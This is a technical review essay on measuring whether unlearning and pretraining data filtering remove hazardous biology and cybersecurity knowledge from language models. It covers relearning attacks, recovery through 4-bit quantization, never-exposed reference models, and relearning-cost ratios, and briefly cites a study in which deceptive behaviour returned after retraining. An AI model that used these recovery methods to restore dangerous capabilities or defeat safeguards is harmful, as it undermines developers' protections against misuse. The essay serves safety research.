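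*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests a method that applies gradient ascent to text on cyberattacks but blocks weight changes in the directions that matter most for harmless questions on similar subjects. In a related test, Ronchetti unlearned 800 passages and then fine-tuned the model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 200 others not used in unlearning. Without the restriction, fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 47.26% to 49.82%, slightly above the 49.37% it had before unlearning. With the restriction, the score started at 48.16% and did not rise.

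Ronchetti counts this as resistance to relearning, but unlearning had lowered the restricted model's score by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of the 1,987 questions, so there was almost nothing to recover. Ronchetti also did not show that the 200 passages were independent of the test questions, which Deeb and Roger's design requires, so the unrestricted model's score might have risen because it learned the material again.

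### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Knowledge can sometimes be recovered without fine-tuning. Developers often compress a model before they deploy it. One standard method is quantization, which replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take sixteen values, and the model needs about a quarter of the memory. Quantization uses no hazardous text, so it can't teach the model anything. If the hazard score clearly rises after quantization, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

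A 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported recovery of up to 83% after 4-bit quantization. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites this result and tests six existing methods and a new one, MANSU, on the WMDP subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent after unlearning, first at the usual 16 bits and then at 4. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.3% in biology and Qwen-3-8B scored 53.7% in cybersecurity.

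| Method | How it works | Llama, biology | Qwen, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global GA | Gradient ascent on all the weights | 26.0 → 31.0 | 36.0 → 37.7 |
| Surgical GA | Gradient ascent on three layers | 54.7 → 57.3 | 43.0 → 46.7 |
| NPO | Makes hazardous answers less likely than they were in the original model | 44.3 → 42.3 | 36.0 → 39.3 |
| SimNPO | A simpler NPO, without the comparison to the original | 25.0 → 25.0 | 27.0 → 40.3 |
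| GU+SimNPO | SimNPO with changes steered away from what matters for harmless text | 23.0 → 23.0 | 33.3 → 44.3 |
| LUNAR | Redirects activations towards those of a model that cannot answer | 62.1 → 63.8 | 50.1 → 51.4 |
| MANSU | Changes selected layers and enlarges changes too small to survive rounding | 43.0 → 39.0 | 49.7 → 46.4 |

SimNPO and GU+SimNPO show the clearest recoveries on Qwen, each regaining about half of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. A developer who tested the SimNPO model at 16 bits would have seen a score of 27%, close to chance, but would have deployed a model that scores 40%.

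Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. Sadhu and colleagues sampled only 100 hazard questions, so each score has a standard error of four to five points. They write that knowledge returned by 6 to 7 points with every gradient-based method, but their results for Llama in biology show no gain above 5 points and no change at all in two cases. Their figures also conflict in places. A second table shows the score for Global GA on Qwen rising from 21.3% to 44.7%, which would be the largest recovery of all. The results show that quantization can undo unlearning, but they don't establish that it usually does.

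Their explanation is that unlearning spreads very small changes over a very large number of weights. If the developer allows the model's error on harmless text to rise by at most ε, they derive a limit on the typical change to a single weight:

|Δθᵢ| ≤ √(2ε / (nF))

Here n is the number of weights that unlearning changes, and F is the average sensitivity of the error to a weight. If n is 8 billion, ε is 0.02 and F is about 1, the limit is 2.2 millionths. Neighbouring 4-bit values for Llama are at least about 840 millionths apart, so almost every weight rounds to the same value as it would have without unlearning.

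This can't be the whole explanation, since several methods kept their low scores. A weight very near the boundary between two permitted values will cross it after even a tiny change. At these sizes, about one weight in 380 would cross, or some 20 million in all, and each would move by a full step. That may be enough to preserve some of the effect.

The low scores that persisted on Llama may also reflect wider damage to the model. In the main results, all three methods that came close to chance in biology also lowered the MMLU score from 60.3% to between 20% and 30%, although SimNPO's MMLU score is 55.3% in the second table. MANSU avoided this damage and its scores fell further after rounding, but they never came near 25% in either test.

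Looking for the facts in the weights would be more direct. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, object that the usual tests of unlearning examine only behaviour. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies the question in two-layer networks, where researchers can read the stored knowledge directly. For full-sized models, Sadhu and colleagues use a proxy. They estimate how much each connection contributes to hazardous answers and how much unlearning changes those contributions, on a scale where 0 means no change and around 1 means that the original pathway has collapsed. SimNPO scored 0.63 on Qwen in cybersecurity, yet half of the lost accuracy came back after rounding, so a large change to the pathway evidently doesn't guarantee that the facts are gone.

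### Choosing an answer and producing one

A model's multiple-choice score can also stay almost the same when its behaviour changes a great deal. Ronchetti gave Qwen3.5-4B 519 hazardous requests that call for a written response. The model complied with 93 of them (17.92%) before unlearning and 8 (1.54%) afterwards. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 49.32% to 48.01%.

Ronchetti thinks the model learned to refuse more often and kept the facts. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, complied with nearly all the hazardous requests both before and after unlearning, which supports this interpretation. Unlearning seems to have made technical answers less likely, which increased refusals in Qwen because it already refused some requests, but not in SmolLM3, which had almost never refused.

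Choosing the right answer from a list and producing one are different abilities, and a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other. To choose correctly, a model only has to find the right option more plausible than three others, whereas to produce an answer it has to respond rather than refuse, recall the facts unaided and put them together. Ronchetti's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the two tests use different questions and the first measures whether the model complied, not whether its response was correct. A cleaner experiment would test the same facts in both formats and grade the written answers for accuracy.

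The difference matters for misuse because, as Ronchetti notes, an attacker who has narrowed a problem to a few possibilities could still ask the model to pick the right one. A low compliance rate does not prevent this, but a chance-level score would, at least for ordinary questions. In Ronchetti's experiments, only the Granite-4.2-3B model came near chance. The restricted gradient method lowered its accuracy from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

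### When a low score may be enough

Safety may not require removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient, and that future work may find a less demanding target that still gives strong protection. Users who can only prompt a model cannot run the held-out-facts attack or quantize the weights, and the developer can test exactly the version it serves. If the developer also uses other safeguards, such as closing the accounts of people who keep asking about pathogens, suppressed knowledge may be of little use to these users.

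Even in this setting, a low score under ordinary prompting is weak evidence that a determined user can't recover the knowledge. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B that scored 25% and 26% on hazardous biology. When they deliberately tried to recover the knowledge, one version reached only 28% and the other reached 60%. The more resistant version, which they had made with RMU, also lost harmless knowledge. It correctly answered only 26% of 100 safe questions on neighbouring subjects, all of which the original Llama had answered correctly. For a developer who can accept that loss, RMU may be good enough if users can reach the model only through a chat window. Given Deeb and Roger's results, the developer shouldn't expect RMU to prevent recovery once the weights are public.

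A chance-level score supports only the claim that this version of the model, when asked directly, picks the right answers to these questions no more often than a guesser would, within the test's margin of error. A developer can use the score as a first check, because a result well above what a model without the knowledge would score shows that unlearning has failed, and no harder test is needed. A developer who wants to say that the knowledge is gone has to try to recover it.

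## Can a model that never saw the domain serve as the standard?

A developer who tries to recover unlearned knowledge needs a baseline. If fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's hazard score to 35%, some knowledge may have come back, or a model of that size may score 35% without having read anything on the subject. A never-exposed model, which is trained without any text on the hazardous domain, provides the baseline. Parity with such a model is also a possible target for unlearning. It avoids the main defect of retraining equivalence, which is that the retrained model still trains on the rest of the domain's literature.

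### The whole domain instead of a list

Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a formal definition. Let B be a behaviour or concept, such as knowledge of virology, and let S_full be every example of it in the training data D. The developer supplies a forget set S, which contains only some representative examples. Unlearning succeeds if

U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D∖S_full)

where A and U again stand for training and unlearning, and ≈ means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable. The left side is the same as in retraining equivalence. The right side now leaves out the whole domain, so the algorithm has to generalise from the examples in S to all the others. If S happens to contain every example, the two definitions coincide.

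When S is only a sample, it doesn't determine the target. A thousand papers on influenza could represent influenza, respiratory viruses, virology or scientific prose in general, and each reading gives a different reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave open how to measure closeness between the two distributions and how large S must be for an algorithm to generalise correctly.

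The definition also requires the model to lose some harmless knowledge. Removing S_full removes whatever its examples taught the model about other subjects, an effect called cross-influence. If papers on how viruses enter cells make a model better at ordinary cell biology, the reference model lacks that improvement, and under this definition the unlearned model should lack it too.

Some capabilities have no S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model may learn from many kinds of picture. Much of what a cyberattacker needs to know probably has no S_full either, since models learn to find bugs from ordinary programming text.

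Like retraining equivalence, the definition fails a model that has less hazardous knowledge than the reference. Parity as a safety target requires only that the model have no more, but even that can give conflicting results on different tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice hazard questions and slightly higher on the cloze version, so it would pass a parity check on the first test and fail on the second.

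Allouah and colleagues (2026) propose a related target, "distributional unlearning", which Triantafillou and colleagues compare with their own. It starts from two probability distributions over text, p₁ for the domain to remove and p₂ for the domain to preserve. The developer constructs a data distribution, q, that is statistically far from p₁ and close to p₂. Success is defined by these two distances, without reference to a retrained model.

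This makes a conflict visible that the whole-domain definition hides in the choice of S_full. If the measure of distance, d, obeys the triangle inequality, then

d(q, p₁) ≤ d(q, p₂) + d(p₂, p₁).

The distance between the new data and the hazardous domain therefore cannot exceed the distance between the two domains plus the departure from p₂ that the developer will tolerate. Virology is far from French poetry but close to vaccine research, so a developer who insists on data far from virology must give up some vaccine research. But the distance between datasets is a poor guide to what a model trained on them can do. For a claim about capability, the whole-domain definition is more useful because it gives researchers a model they can test.

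### Removing whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to building such a reference for hazardous biology when they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions, in a final stage called annealing.

They first built a blocklist. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 papers from the WMDP biology forget set for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, and then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. A term stayed on the list only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of labelled biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained two or more of them.

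The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of those in the annealing stage. The weak filter was identical during pretraining. In the annealing stage, it passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so 4.96% of the annealing documents were removed. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

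The table gives scores in per cent. Chance is 25% on the two hazard tests and on MMLU.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust subset | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
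| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Both filters lowered the hazard scores by much more than sampling error could explain, and general ability barely changed. The difference between the two filters on the robust subset is too small to interpret. The weak filter's apparent benefit on LAMBADA is also too small to interpret, since removing virology papers is unlikely to improve a model's ability to finish stories.

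To match these scores, an unlearned 6.9-billion-parameter model with the same training would need to get about 35% on the robust subset and about 25% on the cloze test.

Even if the filter made no errors, the filtered models would differ from A(D∖S_full). They were trained on some of the remaining documents more than once to reach 550 billion tokens. In the weak version, documents that the classifier had cleared replaced the deleted ones, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Both choices keep the comparison fair in other respects, but they also mean that the filtered models differ from the unfiltered one in more than the missing domain.

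### Removing single words

Deleting a document also deletes everything harmless in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous domain and tried to preserve biology.

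Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine in Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations more active than usual on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of the features was active at all, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would be labelled, not just "catheter".

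The full training data was too large to label with this procedure, so the researchers labeled a sample and trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to imitate the labels. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1. F1 combines the share of medical tokens the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

There were two ways to use the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but never trains on predicting them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This breaks up the surrounding sentences but leaves less for the model to learn from.

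Medical text was scattered across most of the collection. The token classifier found medical tokens in all but about 23% of documents. A separate document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical by the original labels. If all the flagged documents contained some medical text, another 59% of the collection did too and would have passed through a document filter. This explains why token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

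After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA from India and MedQA-USMLE from the United States. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects. It also made correct free responses to common health questions at least ten times rarer, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

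A model of this size scores near chance more easily than a modern commercial model would. Rathi and Radford could not use these exams on their smaller models because even the unfiltered versions scored too low. To compare the whole series, they needed a measure that works for weak models.

### Loss-matched compute

That measure is loss-matched compute. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and it falls smoothly as models get larger and train longer. The method estimates how much compute an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model does.

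For the unfiltered models, medical loss plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales follows roughly a straight line, L_b ∝ C_b^(−α). Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f has medical loss L_f. The researcher finds the point on the unfiltered line where the loss equals L_f and reads off the compute there, C_b. The slowdown is then

slowdown = C_f / C_b.

(The paper's appendix inverts the fraction, but its results make sense only in this form.) For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

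A rough calculation turns these ratios into model sizes. Rathi and Radford follow a standard rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 1.8 billion parameters thus trains on about 36 billion tokens and uses about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Dividing by 30 leaves 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a model with about 330 million parameters. Dividing by 7,000 leaves 5.7 × 10¹⁶, enough for one with about 22 million. The document-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model a fifth of its size, and the token-filtered model about as well as one roughly one-eightieth of its size.

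The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30 because it seems to depend on the straight line continuing below the sizes Rathi and Radford say they trained. The smallest model in their series has 61 million parameters, and the equivalent model would have 22 million.

Loss also somewhat overstates how little a model knows. A model that never trained on predicting the word "catheter" gives it a very low probability, so its loss on medical text is high whatever it understands about medicine. Rathi and Radford recognise that masking acts directly on the loss they measure, so they added the examinations and free responses. Those tests confirm that the effect is large, but they can't confirm the factor of 7,000.

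The slowdown compares two models trained from scratch, so it also doesn't measure how much compute an attack would take. An attacker would fine-tune a filtered model that has already learned English and biology, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

### Where does the domain end?

Both teams had to decide what belonged to the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology, human physiology, neurology and medical genetics, but not public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy or biochemistry without a medical use. They say this boundary mostly follows the topics in their three medical tests.

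That is reasonable for a study of medicine, but a developer could not copy the method for biological weapons. An attacker would want to know how a disease spreads through a population, which is epidemiology. Treating epidemiology as part of the hazardous domain would remove much of what a public health department needs from a model, and counting training documents cannot settle whether to do so.

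O'Brien and colleagues say they do not address the problem and use performance on WMDP as their target. Their blocklist shows the boundary they used in practice. A published sample of 100 terms includes "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". Two such terms are enough to delete a document, so the strong filter must have removed a good deal of ordinary medicine along with the virology.

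The benchmarks would hardly show that loss. O'Brien and colleagues left MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections out of the two MMLU subsets they used to check for side effects, because those sections overlap too much with WMDP. That was sensible, since a low virology score could count as either a success or a failure, but it means the checks omit the disputed topics, where a biologist would be most likely to notice damage.

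Moving the boundary also made little difference to the hazard scores. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in both stages of training, and so deleted fewer documents, the model scored 35.3% on the robust subset and 25.7% on the cloze test, much the same as with the strong filter. These scores alone may not justify choosing the narrower filter, because the blocklist and the classifier were both built from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. They are therefore well suited to removing the material WMDP covers. Other text that would help an attacker, but that no WMDP question covers, could remain in the training data without affecting any score.

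A parity claim, such as "this model knows no more than one that never read about virology," is therefore meaningful only if the developer publishes what counted as part of the domain, preferably with examples of documents just inside and just outside the boundary.

### What the filter misses

Even with an agreed boundary, filters miss some hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled set. They infer that they probably filtered out the vast majority of such documents.

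The evidence for ordinary web pages is weaker than the figure suggests. The test included 9,782 hazardous documents that were scientific papers or papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and 1,027 web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled hazardous. Those web pages came from a pool that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss them. The published percentages support this, because they imply about 194 misses whether or not the web pages are included. Nobody has measured how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two blocklist terms, as a forum post describing a procedure in plain language might.

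Even a 2% miss rate would matter. If the training data held a million hazardous documents, 20,000 would remain, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. A small model may learn little from 20,000 documents scattered among hundreds of millions, but a larger one could learn more.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors directly. They flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, so that medical tokens stayed in and harmless ones came out, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier is right with probability a, and the researcher flips each label with probability r, the final error rate is

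error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and its effectiveness levelled off only once the labels were poor. The last few percentage points of accuracy therefore matter most, and they are likely to be the hardest to obtain in a field where experts disagree about the labels.

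A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to delete anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed up to half of all tokens. The more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, but they also came closer to the ideal of high medical loss with low loss elsewhere, provided the model was large enough to learn the harmless subjects from what remained.

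Starting to filter too late has a similar effect. Filtering that began after 40% of training was around ten times less effective. Filtering only the later stages of training therefore does not even approximate a model that never saw the domain.

### What a capable model can work out

Even if a filter made no mistakes, a model would still be trained on chemistry, cell biology, veterinary medicine and the history of epidemics, and it might infer part of the missing subject from these. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, but some text may improve medical ability without being about medicine. The filter would correctly label such text as non-medical and keep it in the training data.

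A model may need very little material to learn a skill. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, some of which contained a stray sentence of French. Rathi and Radford recall that the model could still manage basic French when given suitable prompts.

Scale seems to increase this ability. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied quality filters, which developers use to discard badly written or repetitive web pages. They trained models on a pool of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full pool, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the full pool.

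In another experiment, Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order. These made the 15-million-parameter model worse. After enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except at the highest dose, eight times as much scrambled text as normal text. They suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" near "Paris", and that a large enough model can use the association.

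This is only indirect evidence about hazards, because Mohri and colleagues measured general skill at predicting text, and an association between two words is much less than a working laboratory method. Still, their results suggest that a larger model can learn something from fragments that are useless to a small one. A hazard filter leaves many such fragments in passing mentions, news reports and reference lists.

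Rathi and Radford's results seem to suggest the opposite, since the slowdown from filtering grew steadily with model size. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few in a user's prompt. They call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Substitutes for a reference nobody has

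Outside researchers lack a frontier model that never saw the hazardous domain to use for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Without those details, a filtered commercial model cannot serve as a reference.

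One substitute is a pair of small models published by O'Brien and colleagues, one filtered and one unfiltered, that share an architecture and most of their training data. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and test whether it then behaves like the filtered one, using any number of tests. This is a much better way to compare methods than checking for a chance-level score. However, the unfiltered model has little hazardous knowledge to remove. It scored 43% on the robust subset, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 65%. A method that works on the unfiltered model may therefore fail on Llama.

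Another possibility is to train filtered models at several sizes and extrapolate their scores to the size of the frontier model. This would give an estimate with a stated method. But if the ability to learn from fragments rises suddenly in large models, the smaller ones would not show it, so the extrapolation could fail where accuracy matters most.

Copying a pass mark from a small reference model is worse. Suppose a developer requires a frontier model to score no more than 35% on the robust subset because the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models scored about that. A frontier model trained without any virology would probably score higher, since it would have more knowledge of cell biology and be better at exploiting clues in the answer options. The developer would be requiring less knowledge than parity with such a model does, and might damage its own model to reach an arbitrary number.

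A developer about to train a new model could build the reference during training. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. They suggest that a developer could therefore train on filtered data first and add the sensitive material later at reasonable cost, keeping the full version for trusted users. A copy saved before that last step would be a full-scale model that had never seen the sensitive material. The developer could also release that copy, which would remove most of the reason to unlearn anything from the full version. This method doesn't help with models that have already trained on everything.

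Labelling is also harder at frontier scale, because a developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. Rathi and Radford relied on labels from Gemma 2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were far more capable than the models they were training.

### Parity at different scales

The larger difficulty is that parity is a relative standard. It limits what a model gained from reading about the hazard, but not what the model can do. If the never-exposed reference model is dangerous, an unlearned model that matches it is just as dangerous.

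The scaling results show how this could happen. In the models that Rathi and Radford trained, medical loss still fell with more compute after filtering, only more slowly. Write the filtered models' loss as L_f ∝ C_f^(−β), with β smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute of the equivalent ordinary model:

C_b ∝ C_f^(β/α).

The slowdown C_f/C_b grows with scale because β/α is less than 1, and Rathi and Radford emphasise this finding. C_b also grows, because β/α is greater than 0. If β/α were one half, for example, a hundredfold increase in training compute would make both the slowdown and C_b ten times larger. Filtering would look more effective as measured by the slowdown, even though the higher C_b would mean that the filtered model was more knowledgeable.

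This hardly matters at 1.8 billion parameters. The equivalent ordinary model has between about 20 million and 330 million parameters, depending on the filter. A model that small can't give useful medical advice, let alone help with a weapon, so parity with it is a safe target.

With a slowdown of 7,000, a hypothetical frontier model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to an ordinary model trained with about 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly half of what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. With a slowdown of 30, it would be equivalent to a model trained with about a hundred times the compute of their unfiltered model, which already scored well above chance on hazardous biology. The true slowdown at that scale could be higher than either figure if the trend continues, or lower if it reverses, and the figures come from medicine rather than weapons. Still, a large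 slowdown can leave substantial knowledge if the original model was trained with enough compute.

Matching losses also doesn't account for the frontier model's other abilities. An ordinary model with the same medical loss would be much weaker in general, whereas the filtered frontier model could reason through a problem step by step, plan an experiment, and use any documents the user supplied. For an attacker who already has some of the facts, those abilities may be more useful than the facts the filter removed.

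The developer of a small model can reasonably treat parity with the reference model as sufficient once tests have shown that the reference is harmless. For a strong model, parity shows only that unlearning undid the effect of the hazardous text, so the developer still has to measure what the model can do.

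## How is the cost of relearning measured, and what bound would be enough?

An attacker who has a model's weights can keep training it on hazardous text until it becomes useful. This works even on a model that has never seen the subject, so developers cannot hope to make it impossible, only expensive. A model's relearning cost is the least data, computation or money that brings it back to a stated level of hazardous capability:

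C(M, τ) = min { cost(a) : h(a(M)) ≥ τ }

Here M is the unlearned model, a is an attack that trains it further, h(a(M)) is the hazard score of the resulting model, and τ (tau) is the score that counts as recovery. The minimum is over all possible attacks, including undiscovered ones. The attacked model must also remain usable, since a model that outputs gibberish is useless to an attacker.

### What an attack shows about the minimum

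Experiments can lower the known upper bound on the cost of relearning, but they cannot establish a minimum. If a researcher restores a model's hazard score with $500 of training, the cost is at most $500. If the researcher spends $500 and fails, a different attack might still succeed for $5.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show that a failed attack can be misleading. They measured how many training steps unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B needed to score 60% on the WMDP biology questions, using five step sizes (how far each update moves the weights). A model unlearned with RMU had not reached 60% after 510 steps at the smallest step size, but took only 23 steps on average at the largest. A model treated with TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, seemed even more resistant at the smallest step size, where its score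 rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. With larger step sizes, it passed 60% in 66 steps.

A researcher who tried only the smallest step size could have reported that TAR survives 500 steps of attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests have the same limit, and think other attacks would probably recover more knowledge from their models. If a skilled team repeatedly fails to find an attack that needs few resources, that is some evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard and how widely the team searched.

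### Steps, examples, tokens, compute and money

Papers most often measure relearning by counting training steps. Zhang and colleagues report that a model unlearned with their method needed 820 steps to regain 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 for a version of NPO. They allowed the attacker at most 50 examples and 1,000 steps.

The amount of training in a step varies between studies, however. Each step covered about 260,000 tokens of text on the forgotten subject in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), but about 30,500 in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. The same 350 steps would mean 91 million tokens in the first case and 11 million in the second.

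The number of training examples is a closer measure of what an attacker has to collect. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) counts examples, though for a deceptive behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge. One unlearned model showed the behaviour in only 2–3% of test cases after training on ten examples of it, but in 88% after training on 25. The number of examples doesn't determine the amount of training, however, because examples differ in length and an attacker can train on the same ones many times.

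Token counts account for differences in text length, though they usually include repeats. Computation, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, also accounts for the model's size. Money is the unit that matters most to an attacker, but it depends on chip prices, and it is easy to leave out the cost of finding data and people who know how to use it. A useful report would give at least the amount of distinct hazardous text and the computation, because an attacker may have plenty of one and little of the other.

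Two relearning costs can be compared only if they use the same threshold for recovery. Rosati and colleagues use a score of 60%, Zhang and colleagues use 90% of the original performance, and Shilov and colleagues use the original model's loss on the subject.

### Relearning and fresh teaching

When training on hazardous material raises a model's score, some of the gain may be recovered knowledge and some may be new. Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test separates the two by testing only facts that the attacker did not supply. O'Brien and colleagues checked for recovered knowledge by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, so those models must still have contained the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change.

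Neither check gives the cost of an attack that uses hazardous text. For that, the natural comparison is with a never-exposed model, which has nothing to relearn and must be taught. The relearning ratio makes this comparison:

R = C(unlearned model, τ) / C(never-exposed model, τ)

A ratio near 0 means that most of the knowledge was still in the model and the attacker recovered it with little training. A ratio of 1 means that the model's earlier exposure to the subject doesn't reduce the training the attacker needs. The ratio can exceed 1 if the unlearning method makes the model harder to train than one that never saw the subject.

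Both costs in the ratio are upper limits, set by the best attack found so far. A researcher who searches hard for attacks on the unlearned model but tries only one on the reference will get a ratio that is too low, and the opposite imbalance will make it too high. The researcher therefore needs to put the same effort into attacking both models, which also need to have the same size and the same training apart from the hazardous text.

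The experiments of Shilov and colleagues nearly meet these conditions. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Their weak filter deleted articles classified as biology, and their strict filter also deleted those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model.

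| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Ratio to weak filter | Ratio to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1.00 |

By this measure, an attacker needed only about a seventh as much biology text to retrain the RMU model as to teach biology to a strictly filtered model. Biology made up 3.7% of the original model's training data, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered model needed two-thirds of that amount, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

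The ratios are less precise than they look. Every step count is a multiple of 25, which suggests that Shilov and colleagues checked the loss every 25 steps. If so, RMU's ratio to the weak filter could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.17, and the two filters may differ by only a few steps.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

Unlike RMU, selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues propose, has to run throughout pretraining. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In the Wikipedia models, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.

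When the model trains on text labelled as biology, the training software updates only the reserved weights. For text confidently labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method is meant to work even when the labelling misses some text. Once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained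 on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the method matched the strict filter's relearning cost without discarding all the text on medicine and chemistry, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. The final model was also slightly worse at predicting general text. Shilov and colleagues tested whether this weakness explained the model's resistance to relearning by attacking earlier copies of the filtered models that had similar general ability. In the later stages of the attack, the masked model learned biology at about the same pace as the weakly filtered copy. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the method matches filtering.

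A single ratio can also hide differences during relearning. The masked model stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps, but both reached the original loss at the same time. With a lower recovery level, the ratio for masking would have been above 1.

### The ratio depends on the reference

The two Wikipedia filters gave almost the same ratio for RMU. Rathi and Radford found much larger differences in their 1.8-billion-parameter models, with medicine as the subject. They measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one, using the step size that got each model there fastest. Document filtering required 1.5 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times as much, and token removal 13 times as much.

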